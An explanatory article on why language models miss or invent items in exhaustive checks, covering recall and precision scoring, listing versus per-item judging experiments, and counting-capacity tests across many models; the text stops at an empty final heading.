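# Why language models miss or invent items when they must check every one

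## What a complete check requires and how it is scored

Large language models are programs that read text and reply in text. People now give them checks that succeed only if no item is missed, such as listing every contract clause that breaches a policy, counting the failed logins in a server log, or finding every defect in a change to a program. Models often leave items out of their answers and sometimes add items that do not belong or do not exist.

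A small case shows the possible errors. A company requires a receipt for every expense above €50, and an employee hands in twelve claims.

| Claim | Expense | Amount | Receipt | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxi | €18 | no | |
| 2 | Hotel | €140 | no | yes |
| 3 | Lunch | €22 | yes | |
| 4 | Train | €64 | yes | |
| 5 | Dinner | €95 | no | yes |
| 6 | Parking | €12 | no | |
| 7 | Taxi | €47 | no | |
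| 8 | Flight | €310 | yes | |
| 9 | Conference fee | €250 | no | yes |
| 10 | Books | €38 | yes | |
| 11 | Printer ink | €58 | no | yes |
| 12 | Hotel | €160 | yes | |

Suppose a model is asked for all the claims that break the rule and answers with 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14. Claim 11 is an omission, because it is relevant (it meets the stated condition) but the answer leaves it out. Claim 7 is a false inclusion, because it is one of the twelve claims but is for a €47 taxi ride, which needs no receipt. Claim 14 is an invented item, because the employee handed in no such claim.

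Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A few lines of code that look up each entry of the answer in the input will catch claim 14 but not claim 7, which does appear there. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, for all the requests in an email that contained only one, using an output format that required at least three. The model returned the request, a neighbouring sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across the eight models in their main test, about 63% of the surplus entries under such a minimum were real text of the wrong kind, and nearly half of all surplus entries passed a check that they occurred in the source. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the answer contains no entry to look up. A manager who looks up all five entries above will find two mistakes but not the omission of claim 11.

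The answer also doesn't show why the model missed claim 11. The model may have skipped the line, or considered it and judged it wrongly. Coverage is the share of items the model considered, whatever it concluded, so a model with full coverage can still omit an item. It can judge an item wrongly because it drops one of the conditions the item must meet. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, an older model, listed Magellan among explorers from Spain while noting in the same entry that he was born in Portugal.

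### Listing, filtering and combining

Answering "How many expense claims in this mailbox break the rule?" involves three tasks. Enumeration is writing out every item of some kind, such as all the expense claims. Filtering is keeping the items that meet a condition. Aggregation is combining the judgments into one result, such as a count, a total or a comparison between departments. Models can perform differently on enumeration and filtering even with the same items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models did better at judging candidates one at a time than at writing out the full list.

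Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, define the complete answer to such a request as the set of all entities in a collection of documents that have the right type and meet every condition. For a long collection, they take answers from separate pieces of text, combine them and merge duplicates. This works as long as the evidence about each item is in the same piece of text. If the receipts are in a different file from the claims, a model that sees only the claims will mistake the €64 train ticket for a breach.

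Errors in listing or filtering affect the total, but they may also cancel out. Removing the invented claim 14 from the answer above leaves four entries (2, 5, 7 and 9). The count is then correct even though the list is still wrong, so a correct total is weak evidence that the model checked every item.

### What a model takes in at once

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own reply. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Within the window, the model uses attention. For each token it processes, it computes weights over the tokens before it and combines their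 information according to those weights. This computation does not force the model to deal with each claim in turn, as a loop in an ordinary program would.

In a single pass, the user supplies the whole input and asks for the complete answer in one response. Many models first write reasoning for their own use, where they can go through the items one by one, but this reasoning counts towards the output limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives that limit as 128,000 tokens per request for the company's models with a million-token window. For example, 8,000 expense claims of 100 tokens each fit in the window at 800,000 tokens, but the model can write only 16 tokens per claim, about 56 characters, for reasoning and answer combined. The same page says that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so a model may not handle all of the text equally well even when it fits in the window.

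### Four scores for one answer

Recall is the share of the relevant items that the answer contains. The answer 2, 5, 7, 9, 14 has three of the four breaches, a recall of 0.75. Precision is the share of the answer's entries that are relevant, here three of five, or 0.60. Set F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67. The strictest score asks only whether the whole set is right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Other answers to the same question show how the scores part ways:

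| Answer | Recall | Precision | Set F1 | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7, 9, 14 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | no |
| 2, 5, 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | no |
| 2, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | no |
| all twelve claims | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | no |
| 2, 5, 9, 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |

The answers with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.89 differ greatly for an auditor, because one misses a breach while the other only makes the auditor spend a minute on a harmless taxi ride. Listing all twelve claims gives perfect recall but saves no work, so recall means little without precision.

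The gap between F1 and the strict score is wide in practice. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scored research agents on 900 questions, many with lists for answers. The best agent had an average F1 of 81.9 out of 100 but got the whole set right only 66.1% of the time. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models short excerpts from company reports and asked for every figure that expressed a given accounting concept. On average, 7.8 of about 41 figures qualified. The best model reached an F1 of 90.4 but returned exactly the right set in only 71.8% of cases. Misunderstanding the concept seldom caused the errors. Eight of the models could name the concept from marked figures at least 97% of the time, yet they missed a figure in 27% to 42% of the groups where they had named it correctly. Their prompts averaged 1,200 tokens, so an overfull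 context window cannot explain the omissions.

All of these scores depend on a rule for when two entries are the same. If claim 2 is the €140 hotel, an answer that lists both "claim 2" and "the €140 hotel" has found one breach. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) uses one-to-one matching, so each entry can match at most one true item and each true item at most one entry. Recall also requires a list of everything that should have been found. A live audit has no such list, so the auditor has to estimate recall, for instance by sampling what the answer left out. Precision doesn't require the list, because anyone can estimate it by inspecting the entries of an answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, note that early methods for scoring long answers concentrated on precision and neglected recall.

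### The arithmetic of completeness

If a model finds each of n relevant items with probability r, and missing one item doesn't change the chance of missing another, then the chance that it finds all n is r^n.

| Chance of finding each item | 4 items | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
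| Needed for a 95% chance of a full set | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.995% |

If a model finds each of 100 relevant items with probability r = 0.99, it misses one on average and returns the full set about 37% of the time. To return the full set 95% of the time, it needs r of about 0.9995, or one miss in roughly 2,000 items. With ten times as many relevant items, the miss rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same chance of returning them all.

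A perfectly correct set must also exclude every irrelevant item, and relevant items are often rare. In a log of 10,000 lines with 100 relevant ones, a model that finds all 100 and correctly rejects 99.9% of the rest still includes about ten irrelevant lines, which lowers its precision to about 91%.

The formula predicts real results reasonably well. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models assessed medical trials for risk of bias, and ten answers in each assessment had to respect the rules that link the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98.88% of these answers right individually. Raising that rate to the tenth power predicts that 89.35% of its assessments would be flawless, and 88.99% were. The prediction for Qwen3 32B was 11.90%, compared with an observed 8.80%. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 2.17%, but none of the model's assessments were flawless. Qian and colleagues' results also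 fit the formula. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed at least one figure in 27.7% of the groups with three to six targets and in 46.3% of those with seven or more. With a constant 93% chance of finding each figure, a model would miss at least one in 25% to 30% of groups of four or five and in 44% to 48% of groups of eight or nine, so the figures in larger groups may have been no harder to find individually.

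Misses are rarely independent, however, and the way they cluster changes the chance of a full set. Suppose the 100 relevant items are spread evenly over ten pages, and the model has an independent 1% chance of skipping each page but otherwise finds everything. Average recall is still 99%, but the chance of a full set rises from 37% to 90%, and each incomplete run now misses at least ten items. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which applies the same formula to lists such as bills of materials, warns that one wrong assumption can set off a cascade of errors that pushes the chance of a flawless list below the formula's figure. That can happen if the cascade also lowers the average success rate. If the average stays the same, clustering the failures in fewer runs leaves more runs complete.

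Misses that fall on the same difficult items every time have the opposite effect. If a model always finds 98 of the items and finds each of the other two half the time, average recall is again 99%, and the chance of finding all 100 is 25%. If it never finds one particular item, the chance is zero, and running the check again does not help. Different models can also fail on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

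A value of r measured on short inputs also may not hold on long ones. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a curve in which accuracy stays nearly full for small tasks and then falls, because errors can be correlated. A trial on twelve claims could be too small to show the fall.

### Finding one passage and checking all of them

Many tests of long inputs hide one sentence in a large body of text and ask the model to find it. The rest of the text is irrelevant, and the model can stop once it finds the sentence. In a complete check, the model has to judge every item. If it is asked which claims in a list break a rule and finds that claims 2, 5 and 9 do, it still has to check every remaining claim, because those three findings don't show whether claim 11 breaks the rule.

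*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) separates how hard the needed information is to find from how much of it the task needs. Counting the syllables in a document, for example, is easy at each step but requires the entire document. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the *Oolong* benchmark on that principle. Each item is simple on its own, but a question may depend on every line. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, sort tasks by how the work grows with the input. Finding a hidden sentence requires only that sentence, however long the text is. Checking expense claims against a rule about receipts requires a judgment on every claim. Finding two claims that cover the same dinner requires a judgment on every pair, or 66 judgments for 12 claims and 719,400 for 1,200.

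A search tool can therefore make a check fail before the model has assessed any passages. Systems commonly search a collection and pass only the k best-matching passages to the model. If k is 3 and four breaches are in separate passages, the model receives at most three of them, so recall cannot exceed 0.75. Zhu and colleagues point out that later steps cannot repair an omission made at this stage.

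### What an average leaves out

Recall gives every item the same weight. Missing either the €58 printer ink or the €250 conference fee gives a recall of 0.75, though the ink is 11% of the money in breach and the fee is 46%. Qian and colleagues describe a report with revenue of €280 million this year and €250 million last year. A model that returns only this year's figure has made no false statement, but the growth rate can't be calculated from its answer.

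Averages over many answers can also hide errors. A recall of 99% over a hundred audits may mean that each audit missed one item in every hundred, or that ninety-nine audits were perfect and one found nothing. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays nearly the same. When the models in *Judged in Company* (2026) judged several items per prompt, overall accuracy changed too little to fail most validation thresholds, but 11% to 22% of the individual verdicts depended on which other items were in the batch. Even larger differences are possible, since two arrangements that each get 20% of the yes-or-no verdicts wrong, with no errors in common, have the same accuracy but disagree on 40% of the items.

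## Controlled tests on short lists: judging each item against listing them all

An experimenter can test whether a model skipped an item or misjudged it by presenting the same items twice, once asking for a list of all the relevant ones and once asking a yes-or-no question about each. If the model answers yes for an item but leaves it out of the list, it was able to apply the rule for relevance to that item.

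A wrong list alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged an item or just left it out. In one case from *SetLexSem Challenge* (2024), an earlier test with small sets of words, a model had to return the members of {ganja, kenaf} that do not occur in {abaca, marijuana}. Both words belong in the answer, but the model returned only kenaf. It may have treated ganja and marijuana as the same word, or simply dropped an item. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* makes the paired comparison between judging each item and listing them all, using lists so short that length is unlikely to be the problem.

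### One list, two requests

The experiment uses 240 lists of 15 English words. Each list comes with one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". On average, about five of the 15 words fit the rule. A short program can apply any of these rules, so the researchers had the full set of matching words for every list and didn't need a person or model to grade the replies.

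A list of this kind, with the double-letter rule, could be:

lantern, coffee, marble, balloon, thirst, puddle, orbit, kitten, grape, window, camel, teacher, velvet, basket, ribbon

Five of the 15 words contain a double letter: coffee, balloon, puddle, kitten and ribbon. In the listing request, the model sees all 15 words and has to reply with only the ones that fit, separated by commas. In the judging request, it gets 15 separate prompts, each with one word and the question of whether it has a double letter.

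Suppose the model lists coffee, balloon, kitten and velvet. Its recall is 3/5, its precision 3/4 and its set F1 0.67. Suppose that when asked about each word separately, it says yes to all five correct words and to velvet, which raises F1 to 0.91. The model accepted puddle and ribbon when asked about them separately, so an inability to apply the rule to them doesn't explain why it left them off the list. Velvet is a different kind of error, because the model wrongly included it both times.

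In the main runs, the models wrote no reasoning. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

### Words and numbers

The main results come from Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers repeated the experiment with lists of whole numbers and four arithmetic rules: even, divisible by 3, greater than 50, and prime.

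| Model | Words, listing F1 | Words, judging F1 | Numbers, listing F1 | Numbers, judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Larger models listed better, but they also judged better, and on words the difference between the two never fell below 0.25.

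Models are mediocre even at judging each item on the word lists. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) traces such errors to tokens, which hide a word's letters, so a model has to infer the spelling from patterns in its training text. The number lists largely avoid this problem, so they are cleaner evidence. The 72B model judged practically every number correctly but scored only 0.79 when it had to list the ones that fit.

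The gap also depends on the model and the rule. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 for listing words and 0.68 for judging them, while Mistral-7B's two scores differed by only 0.04. Among the word rules, Qwen2.5-14B did best at listing words of eight or more letters, with an F1 of 0.76, but it scored only 0.27 at listing words that end in "s". The 0.76 equals its judging score averaged over all four rules, so the gap for the length rule may be small.

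### How a model writes out a set

A yes-or-no question calls for one decision. A list calls for a chain of them, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* expresses the chain as a product. If the answer consists of the entries e₁ to eₖ, its probability is

P(answer) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ),

where every factor also depends on the prompt. The bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second entry given the first. For the answer above, the model chose coffee, then balloon given coffee, then kitten given coffee and balloon, then velvet, and then chose to stop.

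Between "balloon" and "kitten", the model skipped "thirst" correctly and "puddle" wrongly, without writing anything about either. The format allowed it to add "puddle" later but didn't require it to go back. Stopping is riskier than skipping, because if the model stops too early, it omits every relevant word it has not yet written.

Greedy decoding makes such losses systematic. Suppose that after "coffee, balloon, kitten" the model gives "ribbon" a probability of 40% and stopping 60%. Greedy decoding will stop there and leave out "ribbon" every time.

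Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, had Llama 3 models assign several labels to one text, such as all the emotions in a tweet, and recorded the probability of every label at each step. The larger models and those with further training usually put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it, and then put nearly all of it on another. A label often had a probability near zero one step before the model wrote it. On the tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the second label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

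The probabilities also looked much the same whether a model was about to stop or continue, so a user could learn little from them about whether a list was incomplete. Judgments about emotions are a matter of opinion, but Ma and colleagues found even sharper concentration on a task with definite answers, in which the model had to track which objects were in which box.

### Separating the causes

The formula combines errors in copying a word, judging it, moving on to the next and stopping. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* varied the request to see which of these mattered.

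Copying was a serious problem only for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. Of the entries it wrote, 42% were invented, meaning they were not on the list it had received. The share was 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model.

The researchers asked for a checkbox answer, in which the model had to write every word once and mark it true or false, so that it no longer had to choose which words to copy or when to stop. Compared with ordinary lists, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B model and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B model. The ordinary lists scored lower here than in the main experiment because the models had a different token allowance. The 7B model's gain is probably an underestimate, since the scoring program could not read 12% of its checkbox answers.

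The 14B model's 0.53 is still well below its judging score of 0.76. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of constructing a set, but a checkbox answer also requires 15 judgments in one reply, which could lower accuracy too. Another of their tests helps separate these explanations by comparing ordinary listing, a yes or no for every word in a single reply, and a separate call for each word. It scores the words marked yes as if the model had listed them.

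| Model | List the words that fit | Yes or no for every word, one reply | One call per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

For the 7B model, most of the improvement came from separate calls, so judging many words in one reply was the larger difficulty. For the 72B model, almost all of the improvement came from having to give a verdict on every word. That model could judge 15 words in one reply about as well as in 15 calls, though this may not hold for batches of hundreds. It did badly when it had to list only the relevant words. Requiring a verdict on every word probably helps because it makes the model cover the whole list and puts each word directly before the decision about it.

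Word order and prompt wording explain the gap less well. Shuffling the 15 words lowered F1 by only about 0.02, so the gap does not come from an unlucky order. Rewording the listing request had a larger effect, with the 14B model scoring between 0.46 and 0.57 across four phrasings, but even the best score was 0.19 below the model's judging score.

Another possible cause is conversational training, which follows a chat model's initial training on large amounts of text and might teach it to give short answers. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after this stage, using the same prompt with three worked examples. Listing F1 was 0.38 both times. Even before conversational training, the model's lists were too long, averaging 8.5 words when the correct lists averaged 4.9.

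The tuned model, in its normal chat format, wrote an average of 5.5 words per list and scored 0.42. An answer with that length and score would contain about two correct words and three wrong ones, and miss nearly three correct ones. The low scores on words therefore come from wrong words at least as much as from missed ones.

Asking repeatedly recovers some of the omissions. The researchers turned on random sampling, had the 72B model produce 16 lists for each request, and counted a relevant word as found if any list contained it. Recall rose from 54% with one list to 84% with 16. A word with a 5% chance of appearing in each list would appear in at least one of 16 lists 56% of the time, so many of the words still missing must have had a very small chance of appearing in any single list. Pooling also collects the wrong entries from all 16 lists, which recall does not measure.

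With one call per word, the same model accepted about 98% of the relevant words. Its F1 was only 0.72, so most of its errors must have been false inclusions. Accepting more false inclusions to get fewer omissions is often a good trade-off for an auditor, because the same paper found that a model reviewing a finished list is much worse at spotting missing entries than wrong ones.

### Knowing how many answers to give

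Questions that ask the reader to select all correct options pose a similar problem, but their content is harder than spelling. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 models 1,604 such questions about news, law, biomedicine and other subjects, each with at least two right answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right options 41.8% of the time. Non-experts did so 17.9% of the time, so part of the difficulty is in the questions themselves.

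Most models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 90% and a recall of 61%, and selected about one option too few on average. On the word lists, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B wrote slightly too many entries and got many of them wrong, so a tendency to stop early can't explain both results.

Xu and colleagues then tried several changes on three of the models. Stating the number of right answers for each question raised the share of fully correct sets from 33% to 54%, so much of the loss came from not knowing how many options to select. A model can use that number to decide how strictly to judge borderline options as well as when to stop, but the number is seldom known in a real audit.

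Telling the models to examine each option in turn, within the same reply, did not help. The share fell slightly, to 30.5%, and the models selected even fewer options. Telling a model to be thorough evidently helps less than giving it an output format with a place for every verdict.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each item makes a model judge every item, but it does not make the answers reliable. Xu and colleagues tried this on seven small open models and compared it with a method that selects every option whose probability passes a threshold. Six models improved. The share of sets fully right rose from 3% to 25% for Phi3-7B and from 6% to 26% for Qwen2.5-14B, but the other four gained much less. A small distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 9% to almost zero. It answered yes far too often, which gave it a recall of 90% but a precision of 40%.

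### Writing the rule instead of the list

For mechanical rules there is a much better method than either listing or judging. The researchers behind *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gave the models the same four word rules and asked for a short Python function that tests a word. For double letters, such a function could read:

```
def accepts(w):
    return any(a == b for a, b in zip(w, w[1:]))
```

The function compares each letter with the one after it and returns true if any pair matches. An ordinary program then runs the function on all 15 words and collects those that pass.

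This raised F1 to 0.999 for the 3B model, 0.978 for the 7B model and 0.999 for the 14B model, and every function ran. The 3B model had scored 0.26 when it listed the words and 0.60 when it judged them. With code, the model has to get one short rule right instead of 15 words. Python applies that rule to letters instead of tokens, so it has direct access to the spelling, and its loop checks every word before stopping.

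The method requires a rule that code can express. In this experiment the prompt stated the rule, and the model only had to translate it into code. The researchers did not test whether a model could work out the rule from examples. If a company's claims are in a table with columns for amount and receipt, a model could write the test "amount above €50 and no receipt". It could not write a test for "this clause is unfair to the tenant", because that judgment can't be expressed as a short function.

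### What reasoning changes

Reasoning also closed most of the gap. In July 2026 the researchers tested two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the word lists, first with reasoning off and then, on 120 of the lists, with reasoning set to low effort.

| Model | Reasoning | Listing F1 | Judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | low effort | 0.98 | 0.98 |
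| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low effort | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With reasoning, a model can spell out each word in turn, write down whether it passes, and then copy the passing words into its answer. The final list then comes from written verdicts rather than unwritten choices. Hou and colleagues saw reasoning models do something similar with letters. DeepSeek-R1 split tokens into single characters before working with them. When reconstructing a text from a log of keystrokes, it was right 94% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, was never right. On the keystroke tasks, R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer and V3 about 21.

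The extra tokens hardly matter for 15 words, but they matter a great deal for the 8,000 expense claims in the earlier example, where the output limit leaves 16 tokens per claim. The experiment shows that reasoning can fix errors on short lists, but not how long a list can grow before the model starts to skip items in its reasoning too.

The results without reasoning still matter in practice. OpenAI's model page lists "none" as the default reasoning setting for GPT-5.1, so a developer who doesn't change it runs the model without reasoning, which is the weaker condition. OpenAI's announcement recommends this setting for uses that need a fast reply. But most of the evidence for a large gap comes from open models that wrote no reasoning, and it would be wrong to apply those figures to a current model that reasons at length.

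### When there is no rule to restate

To write software tests, a model has to work out the rule itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* uses 164 programming problems described in prose. The Qwen2.5 models judged whether finished programs were correct with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but when they wrote tests from the descriptions, their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. For the 14B model, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected the official solution, typically because the model had computed a wrong expected result. In a problem about groups of parentheses, its tests required an error message for malformed input, which the description never mentions. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's tests improved from an F1 of 0.65 to 0.86 at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but GPT-5.1's did not improve. The errors are mostly false requirements, not skipped items, so the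 experiment is weaker evidence about omissions than the word lists are. It does show that using code is dependable only if the model gets the rule right.

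## Counting tests: where exact totals break down

Counting identical items leaves no rule to apply. Every item belongs in the total, so a wrong total means that the model lost track of how many there were. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used this task to measure how far 205 models can count. Their prompt asks how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as

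a, a, a, a, a, a, a

and tells the model to reply with a single integer. Only the exact count scores, so a model earns nothing for a good sense of the rough size. The models had no tools and could not run code.

### How the limit is defined

The researchers tested each length once, starting with one item and adding one each time. They stopped at 3,000 items, or earlier once it was clear where the model failed. They measured many models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, for a total of 296 measurements.

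Counting capacity is the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of capacity because models make isolated errors. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model counted correctly again at some length above its first error.

To find the capacity, Dai and Fan try every possible cut between shorter and longer lengths. If a model is right at c₁ of the n₁ lengths below the cut and c₂ of the n₂ lengths above it, its success rates are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂. The fit of that cut is the log-likelihood

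c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

Each cut divides the tested lengths in two, with accuracy p₁ up to the cut and p₂ beyond it. The capacity is the cut with the highest log-likelihood among those where p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. That log-likelihood must also exceed the one for a single rate across all n lengths by more than ln n. Suppose a model is right at 95 of the first 100 lengths and at 2 of the next 20. A cut at 100 scores −26.4, and a single rate of 97/120 scores −58.6. The difference of about 32 is more than ln 120, which is 4.8, so the model has a limit, and it is 100 if no other cut that meets the conditions scores higher.

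Measured capacities are approximate. In nine models, five repeat scans around the limit had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of the capacity. But a single full scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, so a capacity of 90 is hard to tell from one of 110.

An earlier version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), used randomized lengths and a different criterion, so the capacities it reported are not directly comparable with those in the later version.

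### How far models count

The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. In 38 measurements, the model used up its output allowance before wrong answers established its limit, so those results are only lower bounds.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
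| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Newer models do not always count further. Anthropic's Opus models up to version 4.6 reached between 573 and 627, but later versions reached only 109 to 179. The catalogue does not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

Context windows have grown much faster than capacity. Between models released in 2024 and those released in 2026, the median capacity doubled from 27 to 56, while the median context window grew about eightfold. The gap looks larger when measured from 2023, with a 1.6-fold rise in median capacity, from 35 to 56, and about an 80-fold rise in the median context window. That comparison is less reliable because the 2023 group has only four models, while the 2024 group has 22.

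### What happens past the limit

Accuracy stays near 100% as the number of items grows, then collapses. In repeat scans, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items and at most 20% of the time at 345. In the typical model, the fall from 80% to 20% spanned about a tenth of its capacity. Someone who tested Claude Fable 5 on 250 items would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

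Many wrong answers miss the true count by a constant amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors. Dai and Fan suspected that the model was miswriting the number, so they asked for the answer in words and then as separate digits, but the missing hundred remained the most common error. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. It evidently counted the units correctly and lost a hundred, though it may have lost it in the reasoning it writes before every answer.

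Other wrong answers are round-number guesses that a model repeats over a range of true counts. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that on short lists of different words, wrong totals vary by model family even for the same prompts, and that the way words split into tokens does not explain this.

The format of a list also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of item and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, format for 6%, and noise and the interaction between model and format for 18%. The ranking of the models is therefore fairly stable across formats, but a capacity measured with commas can be badly wrong for the same model on another format.

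### Why reasoning seldom helps

On the short word lists in the previous section, a little reasoning closed most of the gap between listing and judging. Reasoning helps far less with counting identical items. In 77 models that Dai and Fan could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Half of the models fell between a loss of three items and a gain of seven. A few, including DeepSeek-V3.2, gained a lot. Sixteen of the 77 ran out of tokens, but quadrupling their token limit would have raised the median change to only one item.

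According to Dai and Fan, models miscount identical items because the items offer no landmark to which a model can tie a written note. A model checking numbered expense claims can write "claims 1 to 40 checked, nine breaches" and then continue from claim 41. But if it is counting a row of a's and writes "40 so far", nothing in the row marks the 41st item, so the model has to count the first 40 again to find it.

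The researchers tested this with tasks whose running value can be written down and matched to a place in the input. The model had to follow a chain of links from word to word, add and subtract a list of numbers, or track which of four states a simple machine was in. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of up to 299 links and still succeeded at 320 steps in the other two tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of about 115, still succeeded at 320 steps in all three. The evidence from Gemini 3.7 Flash is weaker because it failed at the running total after 276 updates, below its counting capacity of 352, and the other two tests stopped at 320 steps, also below that capacity.

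With reasoning, 12 of 13 models could follow more swaps when tracking objects that trade places. The number of swaps a model could follow rose by a median factor of 4.6 across all 13, though several of these limits are lower bounds or uncertain. The same models' counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

When a model miscounts, its visible reasoning often does not lead to the number it gives. Dai and Fan found this in 434 of the 697 reasoning texts they read that ended in a wrong count. In 125, the model numbered its own copy of the items and stopped at a round total. In 96, it counted past the true end, and one model reached 1,000 before writing, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In another 140, the model rechecked the count until it ran out of tokens. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so some steps may have been hidden.

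The lack of landmarks may not be the whole explanation. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence without counting it, Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items exactly, five times its counting capacity. A model that can copy hundreds of items could in principle number them as it goes. Writing numbers between the items might disrupt the copying, but Dai and Fan did not test that.

### Looking for the count inside the model

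A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Dai and Fan examined these numbers in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted a linear formula to estimate the count from them, then tested it on counts they had left out of the fit.

When the number of items was below a model's capacity, the rounded estimate from the early layers was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. In the last layer, accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. When the number of items was above capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, but in five of the models it rose by only about 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose.

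The early layers therefore keep a signal of size that does not reach the answer. Above the capacity, however, the formula gave the exact count at most 11% of the time at any layer, so this signal is not a hidden correct total. The evidence for a hidden count is stronger in some smaller models, where Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a late component that overwrites a readable count with a wrong number.

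A model may not use a count even if a formula can read it from the model's internal state. When Dai and Fan changed this readable count at the end of the prompt, the answers stayed the same in almost every case. When they shifted it at all the item positions in the middle layers, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. In the other three, the readable count is only known to correlate with the answer.

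When the target item was mixed with other items, the six models, run without reasoning, gave the right count only 10% to 48% of the time, even though the counts were far below their capacities. A log with failed logins scattered among successful ones is more like this mixture than like a row of a's, so a model with a high counting capacity may still miscount the failed logins. Reasoning may help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, counted up to 326 target digits among other digits, close to the 352 it reached with identical items.

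### Counting in real documents

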